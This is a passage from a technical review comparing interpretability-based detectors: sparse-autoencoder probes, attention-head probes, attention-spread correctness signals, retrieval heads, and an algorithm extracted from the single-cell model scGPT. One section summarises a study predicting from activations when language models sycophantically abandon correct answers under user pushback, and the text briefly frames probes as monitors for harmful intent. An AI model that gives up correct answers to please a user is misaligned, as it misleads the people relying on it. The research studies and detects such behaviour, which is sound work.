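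Other positive results may have the same explanation. Kantamneni and colleagues discuss earlier work in which SAE probes outperformed the raw-activation baseline on safety-related datasets after researchers combined features over all tokens, used every feature in the SAE, and reduced each feature to "on" or "off". The baseline used only the last token. When Kantamneni's team tested the on-or-off step, it made the SAE probes worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to how researchers combined tokens, because the studies also differed in their features, classifiers and baselines.

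### Detection and steering without a trained probe

An SAE can in principle detect a concept with no labelled examples, if someone finds a feature whose description matches the concept. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts. The concepts came from the descriptions of Gemma Scope features, a choice that should have suited the SAEs. A language model wrote texts expressing each concept. The test set also included harder negative examples, in which a related word appeared with a different meaning. The supervised methods had 144 training examples per concept.

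The benchmark also measures steering, in which a method changes what the model writes. A steering method adds a multiple of some direction w to the model's activations:

h̃ = h + αw

A language model then gives the resulting text three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it expresses the concept (c), follows the user's instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

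score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A text that scores 2, 2 and 0.5 gets an overall score of 1, and a zero on any of the three gives an overall zero. These are some of the averages over two layers each in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompted language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
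| SAE feature, picked with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE feature, picked by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference in means is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones, so it needs no training. It detected concepts as well as a trained probe did. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction for detection and steering at once.

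SAE features did badly when picked by description, mostly because of problems with the descriptions. Using the 144 examples to find the best feature raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. This is still below the linear probe, and hardly better than a classifier that counts words and uses no activations. The high score for word counts also shows a limit of the benchmark. The vocabulary of many texts was enough to identify their concept, so the results are little evidence about concepts that depend on context.

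The order changes for steering. SAE features did better than linear probes, which can read information that the model doesn't use. But SAE features still did worse than the difference in means, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, a 2026 paper, disputes *AXBENCH*'s steering result.

### Were these tests fair to SAEs?

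One objection is that Kantamneni and colleagues used the same layer for all 113 tasks and chose the one where raw probes did best. A concept may correspond to one or two features at one layer but be spread over dozens at another. A bad layer therefore hurts a probe restricted to 16 features much more than a raw probe, which can combine many weak signals. A fairer test would use validation data to pick the best layer for each method and task.

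*AXBENCH* offers a partial check, since it covers four combinations of model and layer. The best single SAE feature scored 0.009 to 0.035 below the linear probe in all four. Changing the layer therefore affects the size of the gap, but two layers per model are too few to rule out that SAEs would do better at other layers.

In reply to the DeepMind results, interpretability researcher Sam Marks made the more basic objection that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might not give probes that generalise much better. In his view, these experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect this. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to choose which ones a probe may use. The pruning experiment comes close to this, with o1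 in place of a person, and its gains were small.

It is possible to construct cases where perfect features would help. Suppose that a model stores three concepts, dirt, noise and rude staff, in a vector of only two numbers, as directions 120 degrees apart:

dirt = (1, 0), noise = (−0.5, 0.87), rudeness = (−0.5, −0.87)

A probe for dirt is trained on messages about dirt and noise, at (0.5, 0.87), and messages about noise and rudeness, at (−1, 0). A new message about dirt and rudeness, at (0.5, −0.87), is equally far from both training points, so it falls exactly on the probe's boundary. A perfect SAE would show dirt as an active feature, and a probe on that feature would classify the message correctly.

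*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies new combinations of this kind and argues that linear probes and current SAEs both fail on them. It proposes keeping a learned set of feature directions but replacing the SAE's fixed encoder with a search that finds, for each input, the few features that best reconstruct its activation. This would take more computation than an ordinary probe, which matters for a monitor that must check every message.

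Current SAEs are far from perfect. Nobody knows the true features of real models, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features. The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting these features, while logistic regression probes on the raw activations reached 0.974. The gap of about 0.09 can't be due to features missing from the activations, because the probes found them there. However, the probes had plenty of correct labels, so this did not test scarce data or distribution shift.

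A third objection is that SAEs have improved. The main negative results date from early 2025 and used SAEs released in 2024. Kantamneni and colleagues had already compared eight designs on the small model Gemma-2-2B and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. Researchers have since used their 113 tasks as a benchmark for new SAEs. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), for example, reports an average AUROC of 0.79 with one feature per task and 0.86 with five, using SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. These scores are respectable for so few inputs, but the results table doesn't include a raw-activation probe for comparison.

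*Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that clearly beats older ones on a smaller set of probing tasks from the SAEBench benchmark. On the 113 tasks, it improved on them only marginally, which fits the original finding that SAE features offer little advantage there. This difference is a reason to be careful with claims of progress based on a few datasets. Newer designs have made somewhat better sparse probes, but none of these results shows them outperforming probes trained on raw activations.

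Finally, some researchers value SAEs mainly for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, and a test with known labels can't measure that ability. The DeepMind team accepted that SAEs could be useful for discovery but still counted the gap on harmful intent against them, because people need to detect harmful intent.

### Where SAE probes have won

The best-documented practical success comes from the interpretability company Goodfire and the Japanese technology group Rakuten. According to Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), they wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from users' messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, they trained their classifiers only on synthetic messages, but the classifiers had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. Llama 3.1 8B ran alongside the main model to supply the activations.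 The SAE had 32,768 features, and the probe labelled each token separately.

Goodfire compared probes trained on SAE features with probes trained on raw activations. It tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (the last two are built from decision trees) and kept the best type for each input, which was a random forest for SAE features and XGBoost for raw activations. It also trained attention probes on both inputs. On real messages, the random forest on SAE features found more of the personal information than any of the other probes, with the largest lead over XGBoost on raw activations. It also did better in most experiments with wrong labels, and Rakuten deployed it.

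The comparison looks more careful than many earlier ones, but Goodfire sells interpretability tools, reported the results itself, and shows the recall figures only in plots. The choice of classifier may also have favoured the SAE. A decision tree splits the data on one input number at a time, which suits individually meaningful features better than the arbitrary coordinates of an activation. This can't fully explain the result, since the raw attention probe doesn't depend on such splits and also did worse than the SAE.

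A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, matched the SAE probe when a classifier had to mark the exact boundaries of each item, and beat it when marking half of the item was enough. Goodfire's main argument for probes over fine-tuning is that a company can add new probes for other purposes at almost no cost once Llama is running. That argument also applies to raw probes, as does most of the reported saving of 10 to 500 times compared with prompting a large language model.

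Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from those of Kantamneni's and DeepMind's teams. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in earlier tests. Its SAE had only 8 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, which may have kept the features from becoming too specific. The task also involved single tokens instead of whole prompts, and many of the messages were in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. The language does seem to matter, since on synthetic data SAE probes did better than raw probes for Japanese and for the two languages together, but worse for English alone.

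In *Sieve*, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) also reported that SAE features worked better than the baselines when there were few labelled examples. They used the features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, when it generated code. The DeepMind team regarded this as a niche case, since a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

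These cases differ from the negative ones in too many ways to show which difference explains the results. The critical survey recommends a matched study that uses the same model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning effort for every method. Researchers would vary how they select features, how they combine tokens and which type of classifier they use. For the Rakuten task, such a study could start by training SAEs of different sizes and testing them separately on English and Japanese messages.

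## Do attention heads singled out by analysis make better detectors than a whole layer?

An SAE is an extra network that has to be trained, whereas attention heads are already part of the model. Each head is also small. In Mistral-7B, an open language model, a head outputs a vector of 128 numbers, compared with 4,096 for the residual stream. A detector can use this output, which is the information the head moves, and the head's attention weights, which show where that information comes from.

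A probe on a single head has 128 inputs, compared with 4,096 for a whole layer, so it has fewer weights to fit and should need fewer labeled examples. The head's signal may also be clearer before the model adds it to everything else.

### How a sum can hide a signal

Suppose that one head in the hotel chain's model responds to complaints. Along some direction, its output averages +1 for complaints and −1 for other messages, and varies around both averages with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the detector's accuracy is

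AUROC = Φ(δ / √(2σ²))

Here δ is the gap between the two averages, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With δ = 2 and σ = 1, the AUROC is 0.92.

Now suppose 24 other components write along the same direction. Their outputs are unrelated to complaints, and each varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Variances add, so the variance of the sum is 25 and σ is 5. The gap between complaints and other messages is still 2, but the AUROC falls to 0.61.

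A trained probe can undo some of this damage. If the unrelated components also write their noise to another part of the stream, the probe can give that part a negative weight and subtract the noise. The probe needs enough labels to learn this, and the stream needs enough dimensions to keep the outputs separate. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, which produce 131,072 numbers in total, and it adds these and the MLP outputs into a stream of 4,096 numbers, so some overlap is likely. Dilution should do much less harm to a well-trained probe than to methods that use few labels or no training.

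### The best of a thousand heads

Picking the best of six probes can already turn luck into an apparent gain, and the effect is much larger with a thousand heads. Suppose an engineer has 50 complaints and 50 other messages, and tests 1,024 heads whose scores are unrelated to the labels. The AUROC of a useless head is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₀)) = √(101 / 30,000) ≈ 0.058

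where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of complaints and other messages. The highest of 1,024 independent draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, on average. The engineer should therefore expect the best useless head to reach about 0.69. If the engineer also tests 32 useless layers, the best of those should reach only about 0.62, so the heads would appear to beat the whole layers even though none of them can detect anything. With 500 messages of each kind, the best useless head would reach only 0.56.

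The usual correction is to shuffle the labels, which removes any real connection with the activations. The engineer then scores every head on the shuffled labels, records the highest score, and repeats this many times. The best head on the real labels counts as a discovery only if it beats, say, 95% of these highest scores. In the example, the threshold would be about 0.73. Real heads are often similar to each other, which makes the highest chance scores less extreme. Shuffling accounts for this because it leaves the activations unchanged. The same caution applies to any scan of components, including that of scGPT's 96 heads.

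Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, show how much the correction matters. They asked eight models trivia questions and then objected to the answers, for example with "Are you certain about that?" To predict from the activations whether a model would abandon a correct answer for a wrong one, they built a detector for each head and each layer. Its direction was the difference between the average activations for abandoned and kept answers to the same question. They scored each question with a direction fitted on the other questions, which protects against overfitting the direction but not against choosing a head that scored well by luck.

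| Model | Heads tested | Best head, AUROC | Bar from shuffled labels | Best whole layer, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 0.742 | 0.742 | 0.678 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 0.677 | 0.678 | 0.632 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 576 | 0.706 | 0.700 | 0.617 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 0.840 | 0.821 | 0.778 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 0.800 | 0.781 | 0.720 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 0.645 | 0.649 | 0.569 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 0.650 | 0.655 | 0.655 |
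| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.710 |

The best head scored higher than the best layer in seven of the eight models. (The paper's text says all eight, but its tables show Llama-3.2-3B as an exception.) The best head exceeded the threshold in only four models, and never by more than 0.019. In Qwen2.5-3B, the three heads above the threshold were spread across layers 2, 29 and 35, which looks more like luck than a mechanism. The smallest model had a high threshold despite having few heads, because only 17 questions produced both outcomes.

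The three largest models probably have some informative heads, but they also have the best whole-layer directions, so the heads didn't reveal a signal that the whole-layer directions missed. The scores also don't establish that a head is the better detector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the head's lead of 0.062 could come entirely from picking the best of 784 candidates. Choosing the head on some of the questions and scoring it on the rest would settle this. Aamir and Bin Adil mention an earlier report that individual heads reveal sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but the two studies' prompts and read-out positions differ too much to tell why the results disagree.

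Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out shortcuts, such as predicting the outcome from the wording of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the heads in the first layer beat their individual thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the model. A first-layer head has access to little more than the words of the prompt, so it can't detect whether the model is about to give in. It can still distinguish a plain objection from an emotional one, and some kinds of objection make the model give in more often. The scan would count such a head as informative because the wording does predict the outcome.

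Aamir and Bin Adil set each head's individual threshold at its average score under shuffled labels plus two standard deviations, which works poorly when a few shuffles give extreme scores. For the best head in Qwen2.5-7B, this threshold was 0.924, higher than the one based on the shuffled maxima across all 784 heads. They recommend that others drop the individual thresholds and rely on the shuffled maxima.

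### A head that arranges social groups

*Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found that heads did better than whole layers in a study of social groups. It covers 169 groups of six types, such as age by party (for example, Democrats aged 30 to 49) and race by religion. Robbani gave Mistral-7B short descriptions of a survey respondent from each group and recorded the activations at the last token. The study then compared the distances between groups' activations at a given head or layer with how differently the groups had answered surveys by Pew, an American polling organisation. The score is the rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if both rank the pairs of groups in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

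The best head scored higher than the best layer of the residual stream for all six types, and also exceeded the shuffled-label threshold of 0.34 to 0.46. For a fairer comparison, Robbani chose the best head and the best layer using three wordings of the description and scored them on a fourth. The heads then scored between 0.29 and 0.54, and the layers between 0.16 and 0.51. The gap was largest for religion by party, where the head scored 0.44 and the layer 0.17. For education by income, the scores were 0.54 and 0.51, so Robbani claims that heads did better for only five of the six types.

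A vector of 128 numbers might have an advantage in a distance test regardless of what it contains, so Robbani compressed the stream to 128 numbers at random. The compressed versions scored within 0.03 of the full stream, so size doesn't explain the lead. Dilution fits the results. Measuring a distance involves no training, so noise in the stream counts as much as the signal, whereas a trained probe could learn to subtract it.

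When Robbani trained probes to predict how each group would answer each question, the advantage mostly disappeared. The probe on one promising head in layer 11 gave predictions 21 to 31% closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. But it failed to rank the groups by how much they would agree with a particular question, with rank correlations between −0.05 and 0.07. The correlations were 0.02 to 0.07 for a probe on all of layer 11 and 0.06 to 0.11 for the model's own answers. Averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question gave better predictions than any of the probes.

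The head's map of opinions also seems to have little direct effect on what the model writes. When Robbani replaced this head's activations with those from another group, the model's answers never moved reliably towards that group's real opinions. For race by religion, the answers moved slightly but consistently away from those opinions.

### How widely a head spreads its attention

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use the attention weights instead of the outputs. Their method, HeadEntropy, predicts whether a model's answer is correct from how widely the heads spread their attention. For a head that gives weights p₁, p₂ and so on to the available positions, the spread is

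spread = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

It is 0 if all the weight is on one position, and 0.75 if the head divides its weight evenly among four.

Softmax turns a head's raw scores into weights, and the derivative of each weight pᵢ with respect to its own score is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The formula adds up these derivatives to measure how easily the attention pattern would change if a training update changed the scores. Ostmeier and colleagues suspect that a correct answer depends on patterns that training has already settled, so widely spread attention should be a warning sign. In their illustration, a model correctly works out an aspirin dose from a child's weight but misses that children with a fever shouldn't take aspirin. The attention behind the dose calculation is sharp, while the attention that should connect the weight to the danger for children is diffuse.

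The team looked for this effect in five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. The spread fell more on the trivia questions where the model had improved most between two checkpoints than on the rest. The difference was statistically clear but tiny, about 0.0035. The team acknowledges that their argument also leaves out the size of the update that reaches each head.

HeadEntropy averages each head's attention spread over a section of the text, such as the answer, to get one number per head. The trained version fits a logistic regression to these numbers. The untrained version averages them over all heads and treats a high average as a sign of a wrong answer. Neither version starts from a few heads singled out by analysis, so the method is mechanism-based mainly in what it measures.

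The team tested HeadEntropy on five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and five datasets of trivia, medical, mathematical and other questions. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, its average AUROC was 0.867, compared with 0.868 for a probe on the final layer's activations. The paper reports that AUROC fell by 0.131 for HeadEntropy and 0.299 for the whole-layer probe when they were trained on one dataset and tested on another.

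This would be a large advantage under distribution shift, but the second figure, 0.299, doesn't fit the rest of the paper. Elsewhere, Ostmeier and colleagues give the whole-layer probe an average of 0.739 on new datasets, a loss of only about 0.13. The 0.299 is probably the gap between the trained probe and an untrained average of the same activations. On the three training datasets, that untrained average scored 0.565, which is 0.303 below the trained probe. If so, HeadEntropy and the whole-layer probe tied on both new and familiar data.

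The untrained version's remaining advantage is that it needs no labels. It averaged 0.736, about the same as either trained probe on new data, and adds less than 1% overhead to running the model. It also beat token entropy, a measure of output confidence, which averaged 0.646, though token entropy did better on Llama-3.1-8B. For an engineer with labels from the right dataset, a trained probe is still the better choice, scoring about 0.14 higher.

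The whole-layer baseline might have done better with a different layer. The choice of layer made a large difference in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in an image. For LLaVA-1.5, a linear probe on the last layer predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.620, while a probe on the best layer, chosen with validation data, reached 0.956. HeadEntropy draws on every layer, and Ostmeier and colleagues found the most signal in the middle layers, which their baseline couldn't use.

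Mann and colleagues found that how sharply a model's attention focused on one part of the image barely predicted whether its answer was right, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.51 for three models. A neural network trained on LLaVA's attention maps from all 32 layers reached 0.725, far below the best whole-layer probe. Yet the models do depend on the image regions they attend to, since hiding the 30% of the image that received the most attention cut accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in a smaller model, PaliGemma. Attention can select the right part of an image without indicating whether the later layers will interpret it correctly.

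Individual heads could still be informative despite these results, because the researchers averaged the attention maps over all heads in a layer. Suppose one head puts all its weight on a chair and another puts all its weight on a table. Each has a spread of 0, but their average has a spread of 0.5, the same as if both heads had divided their attention equally between the two objects. HeadEntropy would distinguish these cases. When Mann and colleagues selected the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, the resulting attention features still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness. The whole-layer probe wasn't always good either, reaching only 0.738 on PaliGemma.

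### When the mechanism lies outside the heads

Sometimes an analysis shows that attention heads are the wrong place to look. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether the open model Gemma3-27B can detect changes to its own activations. The researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. It detects some of the 500 concepts nearly every time and others never.

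To see whether particular heads explain the difference, the team took the 50 with the highest attribution scores. It trained probes to predict whether the model usually notices a concept, using the residual stream just before and just after each head added its output. Adding the head's output lowered the probes' accuracy by 0.1% on average, and no head made a meaningful difference.

A probe on the head alone might do well even if the probe after the head does no better than the probe before it, because the head could carry a clear signal that is already in the stream or is obscured by the rest of it. This makes the result weaker evidence against head-based detectors than it seems. The ablations are more convincing. Switching off whole attention layers had little effect on whether the model detected the concept, while switching off the MLP in layer 45 cut the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%.

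The team then examined the MLPs with transcoders, networks similar to SAEs that learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input through a few active features. A regression on 4,500 transcoder features explained 62% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, compared with 44% for the same kind of regression on the injected vectors. This doesn't show that the features beat raw activations, because the injected vector enters at layer 37, while the features come from layers 38 to 61 and so reflect what the model did with it. A direct test would fit a third regression to the raw activations of those later layers.

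### Heads that find the right passage

Selected heads have a more natural use in searching documents, where the attention weights themselves can be the answer. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) looks for heads that attend from a question to the passage that answers it. The researchers put the passages before the question, so that the question's tokens can attend back to them. In a version given by a later paper, *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026), the score of head h is

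score(h) = (1/|Q|) Σₜ Σⱼ Aₕ(t, j), with t in the question and j in the passages that hold the answer

Aₕ(t, j) is the weight that token t gives to token j, and |Q| is the number of tokens in the question. Suppose a prompt contains ten equally long pages of hotel information, followed by a guest's question, "Is breakfast included?" If the three words put 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 of their attention on the page about breakfast, the head scores the average, 0.6. A head that spread its attention evenly over the pages would score 0.1.

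Researchers average this score over questions with known answers and keep the highest-ranked heads. The later paper used 1,000 questions about stories and kept 16 heads of Qwen3-4B. According to *DySCO* (2026), the usual choice is 1 to 2% of all heads. The labels are worth the effort if the same heads work for many kinds of search, whereas an ordinary probe needs new labels for each new fact it detects.

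To rank new passages, the engineer adds up the attention each passage receives from the question in the selected heads. The language model doesn't have to write out a ranking, a step that *Re$^3$Rank* (2026), a later system of this kind, also avoids. In the 2025 study, the selected heads found relevant passages better than the full set of heads. They also beat retrieval heads that earlier researchers had found by looking for exact copying, which misses passages that answer a question in different words. Both the new score and the use of realistic questions contributed to the improvement.

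This is good evidence that singling out heads helps when the tool is based on attention. But the gain is over other attention-based methods, and the counterpart of a generic probe here is a search system that compares embeddings. Such a system can compute and store every document's embedding in advance. The retrieval heads need the language model to process the passages together with the question, so they suit a shortlist of candidates much better than a collection of a million documents.

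The same kind of selection could save memory. While a model writes, each head normally stores vectors for every earlier token. Suppose a model with 1,024 heads has read 100,000 tokens. If 20 retrieval heads kept everything and the others kept only the last 1,000 tokens, the model would store about 3 million entries instead of 102 million. Real savings would be smaller, because heads often share their stored vectors and some heads outside the selection may need distant tokens for other tasks. An engineer would have to find those heads by cutting off different heads' access to old tokens and checking what the model can no longer do.

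## How was an algorithm extracted from scGPT, and what did it beat?

In a March 2026 preprint, Ihor Kendiukhov of the University of Tübingen describes an algorithm that sorts blood cells by type and stage of development. He built it by copying attention matrices out of scGPT and training a small network on top of them. It works without running scGPT, whereas detectors built on selected attention heads need the host model to process every new input. The algorithm beat a neural network trained on scGPT's embeddings on most measures, and it took much less time. Kendiukhov believes it is the first competitive and biologically useful algorithm extracted from a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data for many uses) through mechanistic interpretability.

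### Cells as rows of numbers

Nearly all cells in a person's body carry the same genes, but each kind of cell uses a different set. An active gene produces RNA copies, and single-cell RNA sequencing counts the copies from each gene in each cell, producing a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. Sequencing misses many copies, so a zero can mean that the gene was silent or that its copies were missed.

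scGPT learned from such tables by predicting values that its developers had hidden. The version Kendiukhov used had been through 33 million human cells. According to Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, each token combines a gene's name with its measured value, and the models trained with at most 1,200 tokens per cell. The network has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, or 96 heads in total.

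Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained linear probes on final-layer activations to tell apart four types of blood cells (T cells, B cells, natural killer cells and monocytes), and none of the models they tried made more than five mistakes on a test set of about 9,000 cells. Because probes already handle these easy distinctions so well, a better tool would have to show its advantage on finer ones, such as CD4 versus CD8 T cells (roughly, helper versus killer cells), or on a cell's stage of development.

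All blood cells descend from stem cells, whose offspring gradually commit to one of several branches. One leads to red blood cells, another to monocytes and the macrophages they can turn into, and others to B cells and T cells. Sequencing destroys the cell, so biologists can't follow a single cell along its branch. Instead, they sequence many cells at different stages and arrange them by similarity, starting from the stem cells. A cell's place in this arrangement is its pseudotime.

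Kendiukhov checked such an order against a cell ontology, a catalogue of which cell types develop from which. The depth of a type is the number of steps between it and the stem cell. Depth is only a proxy for real development, since one step may take much longer than another.

### An automated search

Kendiukhov searched scGPT for any compact geometric representation of a biological process, rather than starting with blood. An automated loop with two AI roles, one to run analyses and one to criticise them, carried out the search. It varied the process, the features taken from the model and the method for fitting the geometry, and it covered all 96 attention heads.

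A hypothesis passed only if it met four thresholds that Kendiukhov had fixed in advance. The first was a trustworthiness score of at least 0.80. This score has a maximum of 1 and falls when a map puts cells side by side that were not neighbours in the original data. The other three required distances on the map to correlate with the biological reference at 0.20 or more on randomly held-out data, held-out donors and held-out branches of development. Several lines of search failed. The first strong success was hypothesis H65, which concerned blood-cell development. Its paired null version failed, as it should have.

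*Multi-Dimensional Spectral Geometry of Biological Knowledge in Single-Cell Transformer Representations* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports another search of this kind, which tested 183 hypotheses over 63 rounds. One set of directions inside scGPT seemed to encode which genes control which others, but no layer had a significant signal left after a correction for genes that are simply active in the same cells.

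Fixed thresholds stop a researcher from loosening the criteria for a favourite idea, but they don't correct for the number of ideas tried, and a correlation of 0.20 is a low threshold. Testing on new data is a better safeguard, and Kendiukhov took over from the loop to test H65 more thoroughly. He used cells from Tabula Sapiens, a public atlas of human tissues, and excluded any overlap with the training data. These cells came from 21 donors and formed 616 "anchors", each summarising a group of similar cells. The correlation between map distances and developmental distances was about 0.61, even after he removed differences due to donor and tissue. A frozen version also passed, without retraining, on an immune dataset with seven cohorts. It failed the thresholds on a third dataset, from lung, and Kendiukhov concludes that a high overall correlation isn't enough to establish transfer.

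### The three stages

The finished tool computes a cell's label in three steps:

features: f = F(x)

adaptor: z = g(f)

readout: ŷ = h(z)

Here x is the cell's expression values for 1,200 genes, on a logarithmic scale. F comes from scGPT and stays fixed, g is a small trained network that outputs ten numbers, z, and h is a small classifier trained separately for each task.

F consists of 1,200 by 1,200 attention matrices. Their rows and columns must stand for genes, because the supplement lists genes that the matrix "reads" and genes that it "writes". Each entry is then either the attention between two genes or the result of applying the comparison rule M = W_Q W_Kᵀ to that pair. The matrices can't be M itself, which would be 512 by 512 because scGPT's activations have 512 entries.

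In a normal run of scGPT, this attention changes from cell to cell because it depends on the expression values, but the extracted algorithm uses the same table for every cell. Kendiukhov describes the step as a direct export from the trained model, with no labels and no fitting. The export can't require a full pass over the data, because exporting the table and training the adaptor together take about 100 seconds, while running all of the roughly 140,000 cells through scGPT takes 86 minutes. He therefore extracted a fixed summary of how some heads relate genes to each other, rather than a working piece of scGPT.

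In the simplest version, which uses only head 5 of layer 2, the features amount to a matrix product:

F(x) = α A₂,₅ x

where A₂,₅ is that head's table and α is a constant. Suppose the row for IL7R, a gene active in many T cells, puts 0.6 of its weight on a second T-cell gene and 0.4 on a third. If a cell's values for these two are 3 and 2, the feature for IL7R is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, even if the sequencing missed IL7R itself. The full version pools three heads and records how the result shifts between early, middle and late layers. Kendiukhov calls this shift the drift.

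The adaptor is where the tool learns about development. The most successful version trained on 6,925 individual cells from 23 donors, which covered 34 stages, with the loss

L = L_stage + 0.1 L_local + 0.08 L_recon + 0.4 L_class

The first term makes the distance between two cells' ten-number vectors match the distance between their stages in the ontology. If a monocyte is three steps from a stem cell and a progenitor is only one, the monocyte's vector should be about three times as far from the stem cell's as the progenitor's is. L_local keeps neighbouring cells together, L_recon keeps enough information in z to reconstruct the input, and L_class favours vectors that make the stage easy to predict.

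An earlier version of the adaptor trained on anchors instead of single cells. It arranged the branches more compactly but separated similar types less well. In a three-dimensional view, the AUROC for CD4 against CD8 cells was 0.744 with anchors and 0.886 with single cells. A hybrid adds a penalty to the cell-level loss:

L_hybrid = L + λ ‖D(μ) − D_ref‖²

D(μ) holds the distances between the average positions of the stages, and D_ref holds the same distances in the anchor version. With a larger λ, the branches became clearer but the fit to developmental distances got worse, so the benchmark used a hybrid with λ = 0.005.

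### Against the tools biologists use

For the main benchmark, Kendiukhov made 88 train-test splits. Each held out all the cells of four donors for testing and used 100,000 cells from the other donors for training. Keeping donors separate is important because cells from one person resemble each other.

For pseudotime, the score ρ is the rank correlation between a cell's pseudotime and its depth in the ontology. A method can find the right order but run it backwards, which gives a negative ρ. If it orders one donor's cells perfectly and another's perfectly in reverse, the average ρ is 0. Kendiukhov therefore also reports the average size of ρ with the sign ignored:

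| Method | Average ρ | Average size of ρ | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted algorithm, trained on cells | 0.249 | 0.439 | 71.0% |
| Extracted algorithm, hybrid | 0.132 | 0.364 | 64.5% |
| Extracted algorithm, trained on anchors | 0.093 | 0.235 | 65.1% |
| Palantir | −0.049 | 0.331 | 47.3% |
| scVI | −0.103 | 0.274 | 37.6% |
| Raw expression | −0.044 | 0.266 | 37.5% |
| Diffusion pseudotime (DPT) | −0.089 | 0.261 | 34.9% |
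| CellTypist | −0.064 | 0.253 | 41.5% |

Palantir and DPT order cells by following random steps between similar ones. scVI is a neural network that compresses expression data, and CellTypist is a ready-made classifier. The cell-trained version beats all of them on both scores, though its correlation of 0.439 is still moderate. The anchor-trained version, which uses the same attention matrices, has the lowest average absolute ρ in the table. Performance evidently depends heavily on how the adaptor is trained. Unlike Palantir and DPT, the adaptor also learned from the same ontology that supplies the test.

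Kendiukhov's corrected p-values, some as low as 10⁻¹⁴, make the statistical evidence look stronger than it is, because the 88 splits reuse only 15 test donors, a limitation he acknowledges. If each donor counted once, the same test couldn't give a p-value below about 0.00006, however consistent the results. Palantir produced pseudotimes for only 70 of the splits, so its averages cover a different mix of donors. On the splits that both methods completed, the extracted algorithm's ρ was higher by 0.293 on average.

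The classification results were mixed. The tasks were to identify a cell's branch, its stage, and its type within two similar pairs. For the cell-trained version they were:

| Task and measure | Extracted algorithm | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Branch, balanced accuracy | 0.828 | 0.826 (raw expression) |
| Branch, macro-F1 | 0.584 | 0.621 (Palantir) |
| Stage, balanced accuracy | 0.552 | 0.567 (raw expression) |
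| Stage, macro-F1 | 0.216 | 0.242 (Palantir) |
| CD4/CD8, AUROC | 0.867 | 0.858 (hybrid) |
| CD4/CD8, balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.794 (hybrid) |
| Monocyte/macrophage, AUROC | 0.951 | 0.949 (hybrid) |
| Monocyte/macrophage, balanced accuracy | 0.864 | 0.871 (PCA) |

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers within each class, averaged over the classes. Macro-F1 averages the classes' F1 scores, which also fall when a classifier wrongly adds cells to a class. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cells belong to a rare type, and a classifier finds 90 of them but wrongly labels 300 others as that type. It has found 90% of the type, but its F1 for that type is only 0.37. Such errors explain how the extracted algorithm can have a high balanced accuracy for branches and a much lower macro-F1.

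Conventional methods were significantly better on four of the eight measures, the extracted algorithm led on three, and branch balanced accuracy was a tie. On the three measures where the extracted algorithm led, the runner-up was its own hybrid version, so its lead over the best conventional method must be larger than the table shows. PCA, which won on one measure, only summarises each cell by its position along the ten directions of greatest variation. Plain expression values are the better choice for labelling stages.

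### Against a probe on scGPT's embeddings

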